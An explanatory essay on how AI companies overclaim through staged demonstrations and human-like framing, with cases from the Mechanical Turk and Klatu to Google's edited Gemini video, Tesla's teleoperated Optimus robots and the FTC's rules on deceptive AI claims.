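# Anthropomorphic marketing, exaggerated AI claims, and what the public believes about AI

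## What overclaiming is and how it could change beliefs

Companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) promote it through advertisements, filmed demonstrations, social media posts and robots with names and faces. Most of the customers, investors, journalists and lawmakers they address cannot test the products themselves. Critics say that companies exaggerate, and that this gives the public and lawmakers a false picture of AI, which then affects what people buy, what they fear and which laws they want. The exaggeration is much easier to prove than its effects.

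*Overclaiming* means saying or implying that an AI product is more capable, more reliable or less dependent on human help than it is at the time of the claim. A firm overclaims if it sells transcription software as error-free when the program gets one word in twenty wrong, even if the firm believes its own advertisement. *AI washing*, the usual term among regulators and lawyers, is overclaiming about whether or how a product or firm uses AI. For example, a company is AI washing if it advertises automated bookkeeping while clerks do the books by hand, even if the books contain no errors.

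In a *staged demonstration*, the makers of an AI system edit, rehearse or secretly assist its performance so that viewers infer abilities it did not display. Google's edited 2023 video of its Gemini model is a recent case, but the practice is much older. At an American technology fair in Moscow during the Cold War, exhibitors showed a robot vacuum cleaner that someone was secretly running by remote control, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's Robot Tricks Were Used on Soviets in the 1950s, Too*. Controlling a robot from a distance, or *teleoperation*, is a routine engineering method, but it becomes deceptive when exhibitors let the audience think the machine is acting alone.

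*Human-like framing* is the presentation of an AI system through human words, voice, face or body, regardless of what the audience then believes. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compares matched passages that differ in little except this framing. In one version, nobody fully understands how language models, the technology behind chatbots, "think and make the decisions they do". In the other, nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". *Anthropomorphism* is the audience's attribution of human traits, such as thought or feeling, to something that is not human. Human-like framing may encourage this even when the company says nothing false. In the 1920s, the American manufacturer Westinghouse gave an electrical control unit a face and the name Herbert Televox. Reporters then wrote that it could manage an entire home,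 and its maker, Wensley, worked hard to correct them (*Elektro the Motoman Had the Biggest Brain at the 1939 World's Fair*, IEEE Spectrum).

*Calibration* is how closely people's beliefs about what an AI system can do match what it can actually do. The buyer who trusts the "error-free" advertisement is badly calibrated, and so is someone who refuses to use the same software because they think it gets half the words wrong.

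### Early cases

Around 1770 the inventor Wolfgang von Kempelen exhibited a chess-playing figure in a robe and turban, later known as the Turk. He opened its cabinet to show the audience the clockwork inside, and the figure then beat most of its opponents. A human player hidden beneath the board controlled it. The Chinese commentator 斯马克开源 (2026) notes in *2027——人形机器人“电影宣发”大撞车之年*, an essay on the film-style promotion of humanoid robots, that some observers suspected a trick at the time but could not explain it in a way that convinced the public. A full account did not appear until three years after a fire destroyed the machine.

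People can treat a program as a listener without any marketing to prompt them. In the mid-1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a chatbot called ELIZA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It picked out keywords in a typed sentence and turned them back into a question, as a psychotherapist might. Weizenbaum published how it worked, but people still confided in it. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he recalled that his secretary, who had watched him build the program for months, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. A finding that users attribute feelings to a chatbot therefore does not by itself show that advertising was responsible.

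In the late 1970s Quasar Industries, a New Jersey firm, advertised a household robot called Klatu for 4,000 dollars. According to 斯马克开源, the brochure said it could mop floors, mix cocktails and teach children French. The press was credulous, and people kept asking the AI laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University why Quasar's speech recognition was so much better than its own. Four people from the laboratory went to see Klatu at a Pittsburgh department store. They noticed a man in a blue suit, about ten feet from the robot, who muttered into his hand whenever it spoke.

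John McCarthy, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory and had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, received a report of that visit and a similar one from Detroit. McCarthy (1978) wrote in *Statement on the State of the Art in Robotics* that Quasar called the speech recognition genuine when it could get away with it and admitted remote control when knowledgeable people pressed. He had grounds for doubt before anyone found the man in the suit, because the best research programs then handled vocabularies of several hundred words in very restricted domains, and a single industrial robot arm cost more than 20,000 dollars. For Quasar's claims to be true, a small firm would have had to be ahead of a dozen laboratories in four or five fields at once.

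### The steps between a claim and a policy

For marketing to distort public decisions about AI, four things have to happen:

1. A company makes a claim.
2. People meet it, directly or through the press.
3. Their beliefs shift.
4. Their choices change, or the policies they support or write.

Each link calls for different evidence. For the first, researchers can compare a demonstration with the system's real performance, count human-like language in company texts, and consult enforcement records, such as the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) cases against deceptive AI claims. For the second, they can use audience figures and press coverage. The best evidence on the third link is an experiment in which people are randomly assigned to read different descriptions and their beliefs are then compared. Surveys show what people believe, but seldom where they got those beliefs. Records of purchases,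 bills and votes provide evidence on the fourth link. Causes are hardest to separate there, because a legislator who votes for an AI law usually has several reasons.

Showing that someone made a false claim therefore establishes only the first link in the chain. People may never see the claim, may not believe it, may already hold the same opinion, or may read a rebuttal the next day. Quasar's case offers evidence for more of the chain than most, because the questions put to the Carnegie Mellon laboratory suggest that some people believed the act, but nobody measured how many. Modern criticism of human-like wording has a similar gap. According to Hou and colleagues, arguments against such wording often rest on a "largely unexamined assumption" that it changes how people see AI.

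If a tenth of adults saw an exaggerated claim and a fifth of those changed their minds, two adults in a hundred would hold a different belief. An ordinary survey of a thousand people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so it could not reliably detect that change. A survey that finds no movement therefore doesn't show that the claim had no effect. Small shifts in the same direction might also add up, and Hou and colleagues leave open that possibility for repeated exposure.

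### Three beliefs that marketing might distort

The third link covers at least three separate beliefs: what a system can do, how reliably it does it, and whether it has a mind. People can be right about one and wrong about another. In 2019 OpenAI showed a robot hand solving a Rubik's cube. According to 斯马克开源, the hand succeeded in about 60% of attempts overall and about 20% with the hardest scrambles. Someone who saw only a successful run would have correctly believed that the hand could solve the cube, but may well have overestimated how reliably it did so. For this reason the essay treats a robot video as suspect when it shows a single success in a controlled setting without saying how many takes were needed or whether the robot acted by itself.

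Beliefs about whether a program has a mind are harder to check than beliefs about how well it performs. Researchers can count a robot hand's failures, but they have no agreed test for whether a program feels or intends anything. They can measure *mental capacity attribution*, which is how strongly people say that a system can, for example, intend, remember or feel. An experiment can show that human-like wording raises these ratings. Whether the higher ratings are less accurate is a separate, contested question.

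### Judging a claim at its date

The definition of overclaiming refers to the time of the claim because the reliability and abilities of AI systems change quickly. A statement that was false when a company made it is still an overclaim even if a later model makes it true, since the people who relied on it had the earlier product. Likewise, a rebuttal that was correct last year is poor evidence about this year's systems. Forecasts need separate treatment. McCarthy doubted that the law protected anyone from Quasar's false statements about its future plans, and suggested that the firm either prove its claims or hold customers' deposits in escrow.

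An episode in October 2025 shows how the rule works. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed many problems over his career, and his texts and other people's solutions are scattered across decades of publications. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, indexes the problems on a website. At the end of that month, it listed 1,105 problems, 685 of them as "open", which meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution.

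On 12 October Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, posted that the company's model GPT-5 was "superhuman at literature search" and had "solved" problem 339 by finding that someone had solved it 20 years earlier. The mathematician Mark Sellke followed with ten problems "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Then Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Sellke had described how a website listed the problems, but Weil claimed that nobody had solved them, which was false. Futurism's *Do the Math* quotes Bloom calling Weil's claim "a dramatic misrepresentation". The news site The Decoder reported that Weil deleted the post and the researchers admitted the mistake. It also faulted Bubeck for using the ambiguous words "found solutions" when he knew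 what the model had contributed.

GPT-5 had done useful work, which Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney described a month later in a chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). They gave the model a link to, or a screenshot of, each problem labelled open and told it to search for a solution anyway. It found published solutions to ten. One was a brief side comment in a 1961 paper. The main groundwork was in an earlier German article, which GPT-5 translated and explained. For another problem, it found a partial result and supplied the short deduction connecting that result to Erdős's question.

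The same collection includes a case that shows how an honest overclaim could happen. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 about a question in coding theory that had interested them for years, and after several faulty attempts it gave them an elegant proof. They thought the result was new, then learned that Noga Alon had published the same argument nearly three years earlier.

The Erdős episode is good evidence for the first link and some evidence for the second. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the industry, put the number of views of a post by Bubeck at 100,000. Nobody measured what those readers believed before they saw it, afterward, or once the correction had spread. The episode may also have lowered some people's view of what AI can do. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, took the blunder as a sign that the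 company's path to superintelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier", and wrote that the model had simply scraped answers off the internet. That understates the work Sawhney and Sellke describe, and it was a very poor guide to the following year.

### What AI proved in mathematics in 2026

In November 2025 the mathematician Timothy Gowers, another contributor to the GPT-5 collection, wrote that language models were not yet likely to have the main idea for solving a difficult problem. Six months later, on 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had done so by disproving a conjecture of Erdős. In 1946 Erdős had asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows barely faster than *n*. For infinitely many values of *n*, the model's construction gives at least *n* to the power 1 + δ pairs, where δ is a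 fixed positive number; Will Sawin of Princeton showed that δ can be 0.014. OpenAI had misdescribed a literature search the previous October, but this time it submitted its claim to outside mathematicians who were well placed to reject it. They checked the proof and wrote a companion paper, in which Gowers called the result "a milestone in AI mathematics". Bloom, who also contributed to the paper, asked whether the proof had taught mathematicians something new about the problem and answered with "a moderated yes".

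By August, Erdős's problems had become the source of AI's greatest mathematical successes, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). In October, OpenAI released 372 results that settle open problems or make substantial progress on them, almost all from a single AI agent given a single prompt, as Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reported. On 12 August, Howlett had correctly told readers in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that Anthropic's model Claude had not proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. That stayed true until 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found working with Claude.

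Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The proof was 17 million lines long, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checkers the next day, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes the maintainers of Lean's community blog as declaring "full confidence" in it. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also presented a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Their solution was stronger than the one OpenAI had published in September. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts dozens of open problems that AI, or people with heavy AI help, solved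 within a few months.

Williams's headline credits a mathematician with the Riemann proof, while Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) credits the machine. The proof-checker Lean shows that the argument is correct, but it cannot show who had which idea.

A single success also doesn't show how reliable a model is. OpenAI's model produced the unit-distance proof during a test on a collection of Erdős problems, and the company's announcement doesn't say how many of the others it solved or failed to solve. A benchmark of open problems can supply that count. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also favours open problems because the literature holds no complete solution for a model to reproduce, so a success cannot be a repeat of October 2025. Someone who followed only the announcements would be right that AI now settles famous open problems, but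 would have little idea how often an attempt succeeds.

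## Staged demonstrations, from edited videos to remotely operated robots

Viewers can't check a filmed demonstration the way mathematicians could check the unit-distance proof line by line, because they see only the footage the company chose to publish. Even if every answer and movement in a film is genuine, viewers may still be misled about what input the system received, how long it took, how often it failed or whether a person was helping it.

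### Google's "Hands-on with Gemini"

On 6 December 2023 Google announced Gemini, a model that works with images as well as text, and released a video called "Hands-on with Gemini". In it, a pair of hands draws, plays games and moves objects on a table while someone asks questions aloud. The model answers aloud almost at once. It comments on a drawing of a duck as the lines appear and says "What the quack!" about a blue toy duck. It follows a ball of paper under shuffled cups and puts drawings of the Sun, Earth and Saturn in the right order. The video had a million views within about a day, according to the technology site TechCrunch.

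The conversation never took place. Google told Bloomberg that its staff had filmed the scenes first, then given the model still frames from the footage with typed questions. Tom's Hardware reported in *Google admits the Gemini AI demo hands-on video was staged* that they dubbed in the voice afterwards. Google had published many of the typed prompts on launch day, in a post by one of its creative directors, and they show how much help the model had.

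In one scene, a hand silently makes three gestures, and the model immediately names the game as rock, paper, scissors. *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023) describes a different exchange. Given the pictures one at a time, the model described an open hand, a person knocking on a door, and a hand showing the number two. It named the game only when it received all three pictures together, with a question about what the person was doing and the words "Hint: it's a game." In the scene about the planets, the spoken question is only whether the order is correct, but the typed prompt also told the model to consider the distance from the Sun.

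The cup game needed the most preparation. Google's staff typed out the three cup positions, then two worked examples, each stating which cups had moved and where the ball now was. The model worked out a swap by itself only after this. Chen adds that it did not always succeed, and that swapping two empty cups sometimes confused it. The video shows none of this. Chen's post does not explain the duck sequence, which led TechCrunch to doubt that scene too. Google also did not specify whether the video showed Gemini Pro, which people could already use, or the stronger Ultra, planned for release the following year.

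Google stated at the start of the video that it had shortened sequences throughout. In the description, below the "more" button, it added that it had reduced the model's delays and shortened its answers, and it linked to Chen's post. Kelley Drye, a law firm that advises advertisers, described both notices. They were true but covered only length and speed. Viewers had to open the description and follow the link to learn that the model had received typed text and still pictures.

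Google's executives then defended the video in ways that are hard to reconcile. Sissie Hsiao, a vice president, told a conference that it was "completely real", with real prompts and responses, and that Google had only shortened parts of it, according to Robison (2023), in *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*. She was defending it as a record of what the model did. Oriol Vinyals, a research vice president at the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, instead wrote that it illustrated what products built with Gemini "could look like". Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had presented the video as a record when he shared it, writing that the best way to understand Gemini's abilities was "to see them in action".

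A reader commenting at Tom's Hardware made a better case than either of them, arguing that the model did do the reasoning and Google merely left out the routine steps of turning speech into text and extracting pictures from video. The point about speech is fair, since software had long been able to transcribe a spoken question. But picking the frames was not routine, because a person chose the moments that mattered and the model never had to find them in a moving scene. The hints also gave the model part of the reasoning. Gemini could answer questions about pictures, as the video suggests, but Google had not shown that it could follow a live scene unaided.

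In 2024 the National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's self-regulatory body, examined whether the video accurately showed how Gemini responds to voice and video, and how quickly. Google agreed to remove the video from search results and show it only alongside Chen's post. The division was not concerned that the video and post together would mislead consumers, and it closed the case without ruling on the video as the first million viewers saw it.

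### The Duplex calls

Google had faced similar suspicions five years earlier over another demonstration, which proved mostly genuine. In May 2018 Pichai played his audience recordings of Duplex, a program that makes phone calls, booking a haircut and calling a restaurant. The engineers Leviathan and Matias (2018), in *Google Duplex*, described such recordings as conversations between "a fully automatic computer system and real businesses". They had designed the voice to seem human. The program inserted "hmm" and "uh" while it was still processing, and their user studies found that these hesitations made conversations sound more natural.

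Axios' *What Google isn't telling us about its AI demo* (2018) gave several reasons to doubt the demo. Neither business in the recordings gave its name when it answered, but all of the more than two dozen salons and restaurants that the reporters called did so immediately. The recordings seemed to have no background noise, and nobody asked for the customer's phone number. Google refused to name the businesses, even in return for a written promise of confidentiality, and did not answer when Axios asked whether it had edited the calls.

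Google had edited the recordings to hide the names. Reporters soon believed they had traced the restaurant to Saratoga, California, where an employee said that Google's assistant had made the call and that Google had given no warning. PhoneArena called the restaurant and got the same confirmation, as reported in *Was the Google Duplex demo at Google I/O faked?* The identification is a little weaker than it looks, because it relied partly on a photograph of two Google engineers at a meal, which Leviathan and Matias pair with a different recording from the restaurant call at the top of their post. Still, the edit accounts for the missing names, and Pressman and Lashinsky (2018) noted in *Data Sheet—Google's Duplex AI Proves Its Powers and Limitations* that Google let a few reporters see Duplex working the next month.

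Listeners could not learn from a recording of a successful call how often Duplex needed a person. Leviathan and Matias had written that it completed most of its tasks alone and passed the others to a human operator. A year later, Google told the New York Times that a person began about 25% of the calls and that 15% needed a person to step in, according to Engadget's *Many Google Duplex calls are from real people instead of AI* (2019). Duplex therefore handled about 60% of calls alone if the 15% refers to all calls, or about 64% if it refers only to calls that the program began, so "most" was accurate either way. Duplex did worse in the newspaper's own tests, where people completed three out of four successful bookings.

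Someone who heard the recordings in 2018 would have been right that a program could book a haircut by telephone, but might have greatly overestimated how many such calls it made by itself. The Gemini video could mislead viewers more, because it showed a different task from the one the model had performed.

### Three ways to control a robot

Hidden human help matters most with robots, where a person can supply all the intelligence and the machine only the body. The NESS's *Tesla Demonstrated its Optimus Robot* (2024), a post on a sceptics' society blog, reports an interview with the roboticist Christian Hubicki and distinguishes three kinds of control. A *pre-programmed* robot follows stored movements. An *autonomous* robot uses its own software to decide what to do in real time. A *teleoperated* robot has a human operator, who may wear a motion-capture suit or a virtual-reality headset.

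A single robot can combine autonomous and remotely operated functions. Walking requires constant small corrections based on feedback about position and balance, which operators did not receive with the technology of 2024. A humanoid robot that walked up to a guest and poured a drink at that time could therefore have been balancing by itself while a person in another room moved its arms. Autonomy often has to be assessed separately for a robot's legs, hands and voice.

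Footage of a pre-programmed dance is evidence that a robot has strong motors and good balance, but not that it would notice a chair in its way. When a teleoperated robot fills a glass, the footage shows that its hands can hold and tilt a bottle, while the operator does the seeing and judging. Only autonomous footage is evidence about the software, and only for the setting shown and the attempts the company chose to include.

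It is hard to tell from film whether a robot is following a stored routine, being teleoperated or acting autonomously. Viewers may be able to spot a stored routine if something in the scene moves and the robot doesn't adjust. Teleoperated and autonomous robots both react to events, so they can look alike. Hubicki and other roboticists recognised teleoperation at Tesla's 2024 event from the way the robots' upper bodies moved. The robots' speech was another clue, because each had a different voice and replied immediately, with gestures. Most viewers lack that training and have to rely on what the company tells them.

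Viewers also tend to misjudge which feats are difficult for robots. Karol Hausman, a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, told the newsletter Understanding AI that people, himself included, "are not very good at judging progress in robotics". A robot that can perform acrobatics, which are very hard for humans, may still struggle to pick up a drinks can. A backflip is therefore poor evidence that a robot can do housework, even if the company has labelled the demonstration accurately.

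### Tesla's Optimus in 2024 and 2025

On 10 October 2024 the carmaker Tesla held an event called "We, Robot" on a film studio lot near Los Angeles, where it introduced a driverless taxi. Its humanoid robot, Optimus, mixed with the guests, poured drinks and played rock, paper, scissors. Elon Musk, the chief executive, told the crowd that the robot would be able to teach, babysit, walk the dog and mow the lawn: "Whatever you can think of, it will do." He expected it to cost 20,000 to 30,000 dollars.

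Employees elsewhere oversaw many of these interactions, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg, whose report The Star published as *Tesla Optimus Bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event*. The robots walked by themselves. One of the sources said Musk had asked for Optimus only about three weeks before the event, too late to get the software ready. Milan Kovac, an Optimus engineer, then wrote publicly that "of course they were human assisted to some extent", as quoted in Axios' *Tesla Optimus humanoid robot needed human help at AI event* (2024).

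Some guests heard this at the event. *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that one robot's voice said it was "assisted by a human" and "not yet fully autonomous". The NESS adds that no operator lied when a guest asked directly and that Tesla apparently never claimed the robots were fully autonomous. But the operators were out of sight, and Musk did not mention them on the webcast. Quasar had handled questions about Klatu in much the same way. Because this kind of disclosure depends on guests asking, it does not reach people watching at home.

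Musk's list of chores was a forecast, and the demonstration seemed to support it. Adam Jonas, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, was not misled and called the event a demonstration of "degrees of freedom and agility", meaning joints and motors. Hubicki thought the harm was that the event distorted comparisons between companies. Tesla and its rivals were competing over autonomous control, and a viewer who did not know that people were operating the robots remotely would have thought Tesla was years further ahead than it was.

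A week after the event, Tesla published a video of Optimus exploring a space it had not encountered before and avoiding people and obstacles, with on-screen text describing this as autonomous. The NESS welcomed the labels stating how the robot was controlled and the playback speed, but noted that the setting was controlled, that nobody outside Tesla knew how many takes the video had needed, and that the robot did only some of what it had done at the party.

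In October 2025 Elon Musk described a video of Optimus practising martial arts as "AI, not tele-operated", and said of the robot's mock fight with the actor Jared Leto at a film premiere that "Nobody was controlling it." Even if both statements are true, Optimus may have been performing rehearsed movements near Leto rather than responding to him.

In early December, an Optimus robot handing out water bottles at "Autonomy Visualized", a Tesla event in Miami, knocked some of them off the table, raised both hands to its head and fell over backwards. People who watched the video online thought the gesture looked like an operator pulling off a headset. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports this as speculation and says the cause is unknown. Tesla did not immediately respond to questions.

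The gesture is consistent with teleoperation, and Tesla had used operators at an event before. But Tesla had also trained its robots with workers in motion-capture suits and virtual-reality headsets, and software that learned from recordings of people in headsets might reproduce the movement of taking one off. The footage alone can't show which explanation is right. A label on the robot or an operator in plain view would have settled the question. The answer matters financially because Musk has projected that Optimus could come to represent up to 80% of Tesla's value.

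### Humanoid videos in 2026

In June 2026 Qualia, a Swedish start-up and partner of Google DeepMind, published a promotional film in which a humanoid walks into a kitchen and washes the dishes. Viewers noticed that it moved too gracefully and wore cloth, which would hamper a real robot's cooling and sensors. The robot was a person in costume, according to Spider's Web's *Pokazali "robota" przyszłości. Bardzo szybko musieli się tłumaczyć* (2026). When a user on X asked what the robot was, Qualia's founder, Fabian Kerj, replied that it was not real, because the company builds infrastructure for training robots and makes no hardware. He added that the film had at least got people's attention.

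Kerj's explanation is a poor defence of the film. If Qualia's product is training infrastructure, footage of a costumed person washing up is no evidence for it. The film differs from the Optimus party in that viewers quickly caught the trick from the footage itself. In 2021 Tesla used a dancer in a tight bodysuit to present its own robot project, but the costume was obvious.

The Norwegian-American company 1X has been more open about its home robot, NEO, though viewers still had to pay attention to tell which actions were autonomous. When the Wall Street Journal tested NEO in October 2025, a voice explained that a remote operator was working from another room in the building. Commenting on that test, the reviewer Marques Brownlee noted that 1X had labelled two scenes in its own launch video as autonomous, in which NEO answers the door and puts away dishes. Bernt Børnich of 1X confirmed that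 everything the video presented as AI was fully autonomous. 1X tells customers that NEO works by itself by default and that they can schedule a company "Expert" to guide it remotely through chores it does not know. 1X uses recordings from these sessions as training data so that NEO can learn to work without remote help.

These details come from Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), which also counted how often makers tell viewers who is in control. On 28 October 2026, Token Runner examined ten videos from six companies. Three, all from the American company Figure, described the robot as autonomous, and one from AGIBOT was partly labelled. Five gave no information about who was in control, including three from Boston Dynamics and one each from Unitree and UBTECH. Token Runner did not check the tenth, from 1X, because it had no captions.

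Token Runner concludes that half of the makers' most-watched videos do not say whether the robot is acting by itself, and that none says when a person is controlling it. The data are too weak to support either claim. Boston Dynamics and Figure supply six of the ten videos, so adding or dropping one company's films would change the proportions a good deal. "Most-watched" is also a loose description, since only four of the ten had passed a million views on YouTube. One video was not checked, so "none" can apply to at most nine. Labelling also varies between posts by the same company. Unitree labelled a September film "Fully Autonomous" but not the October launch post for its newest robot, which had 14.7 million impressions on X.

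The evidence shows only that in late October 2026, at least three leading makers had prominent videos online that didn't say how the robots were controlled. Token Runner points out that a label records the maker's own claim about the robot, which nobody outside the company has tested.

### Staging techniques and the disclosures that would prevent them

The cases above, with the general practices that Hubicki and the NESS describe, yield ten techniques. Several often occur in the same film.

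| Technique | False inference it invites | Disclosure that would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting delays or speeding up footage (Gemini; many robot videos) | The system works at the speed on screen | Playback speed, or a running clock, on screen throughout |
| Replacing the real input (typed text and stills in place of speech and video) | The system understands live speech and moving scenes | The actual input, shown beside each answer |
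| Leaving out hints and worked examples (Gemini's cup game) | The system solved the problem unaided | The full prompt, on screen or read aloud |
| Publishing only the successes | The system is reliable | The number of attempts and failures |
| Hiding an operator (Optimus, 2024) | The robot perceives and decides for itself | "Teleoperated" on screen; at live events, the operator in view |
| Replaying a stored routine | The robot is responding to its surroundings | "Pre-programmed" on screen |
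| Labelling only the autonomous scenes (NEO) | The unlabelled scenes are autonomous too | A label on every scene |
| Choosing an easy or familiar setting | The robot would cope anywhere | Whether the robot had trained in that place or with those objects |
| Keeping people behind an automated service (Duplex) | The software handles every case | The share of cases in which a person takes part |
| Using an actor or a machine that does not exist (Qualia) | The product exists | "Actor in costume" or "concept film", from the first frame |

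Where a disclosure appears matters as much as its wording. Google explained the Gemini video accurately in Chen's post, but the post was one click beyond the video's description, which many viewers would never have opened. Tesla's operators told the truth to guests who asked. Most of the audience could easily have missed either disclosure.

Publishing only successes may be the hardest technique to spot, because nothing in the footage is false. If a robot succeeds on one attempt in five, as OpenAI's robot hand did on the hardest cube scrambles, and attempts are independent, the chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A company that films ten takes therefore has about an 89% chance of recording at least one success, and that clip will look the same as one from a robot that never fails.

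### The defence that every demonstration is edited

Companies can reply that all demonstrations are edited and rehearsed, that audiences know this, and that they are meant to show where the technology is heading. Even TechCrunch, which called the Gemini video a fake, expected such videos to be "half factual, half aspirational". It wrote that nobody would have minded if Google had opened the video by calling it a stylised representation of its tests.

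Some edits are harmless. Removing the names of the salon and the restaurant from the Duplex calls protected two businesses without changing what a listener would conclude about the program. One possible test is whether a reasonable viewer would believe something different about the system if the missing material were restored. Restoring the typed hints and still pictures to the Gemini video would have changed the viewer's idea of what the model was doing. The same question has come up in lawsuits over Tesla's self-driving video and Apple's advertisements for its assistant Siri.

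Viewers could reasonably take these early demonstrations as hints about the future. By mid-2025, Google's Gemini app could hold a spoken conversation about live pictures from a phone's camera, which is roughly what the 2023 video had depicted. Tesla followed its 2021 dancer with a prototype that people had to carry onto the stage in 2022 and robots that walked among guests in 2024.

But a film can correctly show where a technology is heading without showing when it will arrive. Quasar's Klatu anticipated household robots nearly fifty years before anyone could order a NEO. Investors choosing between companies and legislators deciding whether a law is urgent want to know how soon and how reliably a machine will work, and editing conceals both. The defence also depends on the company having presented the film as a vision, but Pichai presented Gemini's capabilities as current when he invited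 people to see them in action.

Safety is a separate argument for using operators. Humanoid robots are heavy and can injure someone just by falling over, so the NESS considers it quite dangerous to let fully autonomous robots mingle with a crowd. That is a good reason for Tesla to have used operators in October 2024, but not for keeping them out of sight, since guests would have been just as safe if they could see the operators.

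### How many viewers the demonstrations misled

Nobody knows what viewers came to believe from these videos. The Gemini video drew a million views in about a day, and 1X's post of its NEO launch video on X received more than 69 million impressions. Neither figure measures beliefs, and an impression only counts an appearance on a screen, so one person can account for several without watching any of the video.

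Professionals who study Tesla disagreed about the robots at "We, Robot". Gene Munster, an investor, acknowledged that they were remotely controlled and admitted he had been "fooled" at the event. Dan Ives, an analyst at Wedbush, thought Optimus was potentially much closer to reality than people had supposed. Jonas thought the event revealed nothing new about the robot. Tesla's shares had their worst day in more than two months after the event, but observers had also complained that the plans for the driverless taxi were vague, so the drop is not a clear measure of how investors judged the robots.

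The cases are also an unrepresentative sample of demonstrations. Each is known because a Bloomberg reporter, a sceptical news site or a user of X caught it or asked about it. The record lacks stagings that nobody noticed and honest demonstrations that gave journalists nothing to write about, so it cannot be used to estimate what share of AI demonstrations mislead or whether that share is rising. To learn how many viewers a film misleads, researchers would need an experiment that compares it with a properly labelled version.

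### What humanoid robots could do in late 2026

Humanoid robots improved a great deal between the party in Los Angeles and the end of 2026. In July Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2, which it says provides whole-body control "from feet to fingertips" and lets robots work together (Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). One AI model can now walk a humanoid across a room and tidy up, although its dexterity still lags, according to Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids*. Google is now testing whether that intelligence will hold up in the real world, Rogers reports in *Google DeepMind wants to build an AI brain*.

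In September 2026, Figure published success rates for its robots, which are more useful than a film. It tested the robots in 30 homes they had never been in, using one fixed version of the software for each task across all the homes, and counted any attempt where a person had to intervene for safety as a failure. According to Token Runner, robots whose software had first learned from videos of people succeeded 56% of the time, while otherwise identical robots without that training succeeded 9% of the time. These rates compare two training methods, so they don't measure progress over a year. Figure ran the test itself and cautioned that general humanoid robotics is not solved.

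If the robot's attempts were independent of one another, a 56% success rate would let it complete two chores in a row 31% of the time and five in a row about 6% of the time. An owner would have to stay nearby, and a film of five perfect chores would greatly overstate the robot's reliability. But by Figure's own count, its robots now succeed more often than not in houses that are new to them, with nobody at the controls, so it would be wrong to conclude from the Optimus party or the fall in Miami that humanoids can work only by remote control.

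## The FTC's cases against deceptive AI claims

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is mainly responsible for policing deceptive advertising. It can demand a company's own test results, whereas reporters who doubt a demonstration have to rely on the footage or an employee willing to talk. If the results don't support the advertisement, the FTC can put the company under a legal order. Its commissioners vote on each case. Since September 2024 it has brought a series of cases over claims about AI, often publishing screenshots of the advertisements beside its account of the product.

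### The deception test

The agency brings these cases under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive" conduct in commerce. Under the test that the FTC set out in 1983 and restated in FTC (2016), a company's representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably under the circumstances. It is material if it would probably affect what those consumers do or decide. A transcription firm that lies about its error rate makes a material claim, while one that misstates its founding year probably does not.

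A deceptive claim can be implied, and omissions count too, so an advertisement can deceive even if every sentence in it is true. Google's Gemini video raised this kind of question because it included accurate notices about speed but didn't mention the typed hints. The advertising industry's self-regulatory body examined the video, rather than the FTC.

The FTC can establish deception without proving what the company believed. It also need not prove actual injury, such as lost money, according to a staff outline published by NYIPLA, a New York association of intellectual-property lawyers. A successful case is therefore good evidence that a company made a misleading claim. Commissioners and their lawyers judge whether the claim was likely to mislead, and they seldom have measurements of what customers thought.

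An advertiser must also have evidence, or *substantiation*, for a factual claim before making it. Under its policy statement on substantiation, the FTC expects a firm that advertises "tests prove" to have at least the proof it mentions. If an advertisement mentions no proof, the agency assumes that consumers expect the firm to have a "reasonable basis" for the claim. How much evidence that requires depends on factors such as the type of product, the harm a false claim would do and the cost of testing.

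If a company advertises its software as 95% accurate based on a guess, and the guess happens to be right, the claim is unsubstantiated but not exaggerated. FTC complaints often charge in a single count that a claim was false, misleading or unsubstantiated, so a settlement does not always establish which of these it was.

### Orders, refunds and suppliers

When the commissioners have "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law, they can issue a complaint. Many companies settle by accepting a *consent order*, usually without admitting wrongdoing. The FTC publishes the proposed order, takes comments for 30 days and then votes on whether to make it final. A final order legally binds the company's future conduct, and each violation can cost up to $53,088, according to the FTC. The agency usually takes schemes that it regards as outright fraud to federal court. The court can halt the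 business and appoint a receiver, an outsider who takes control of it.

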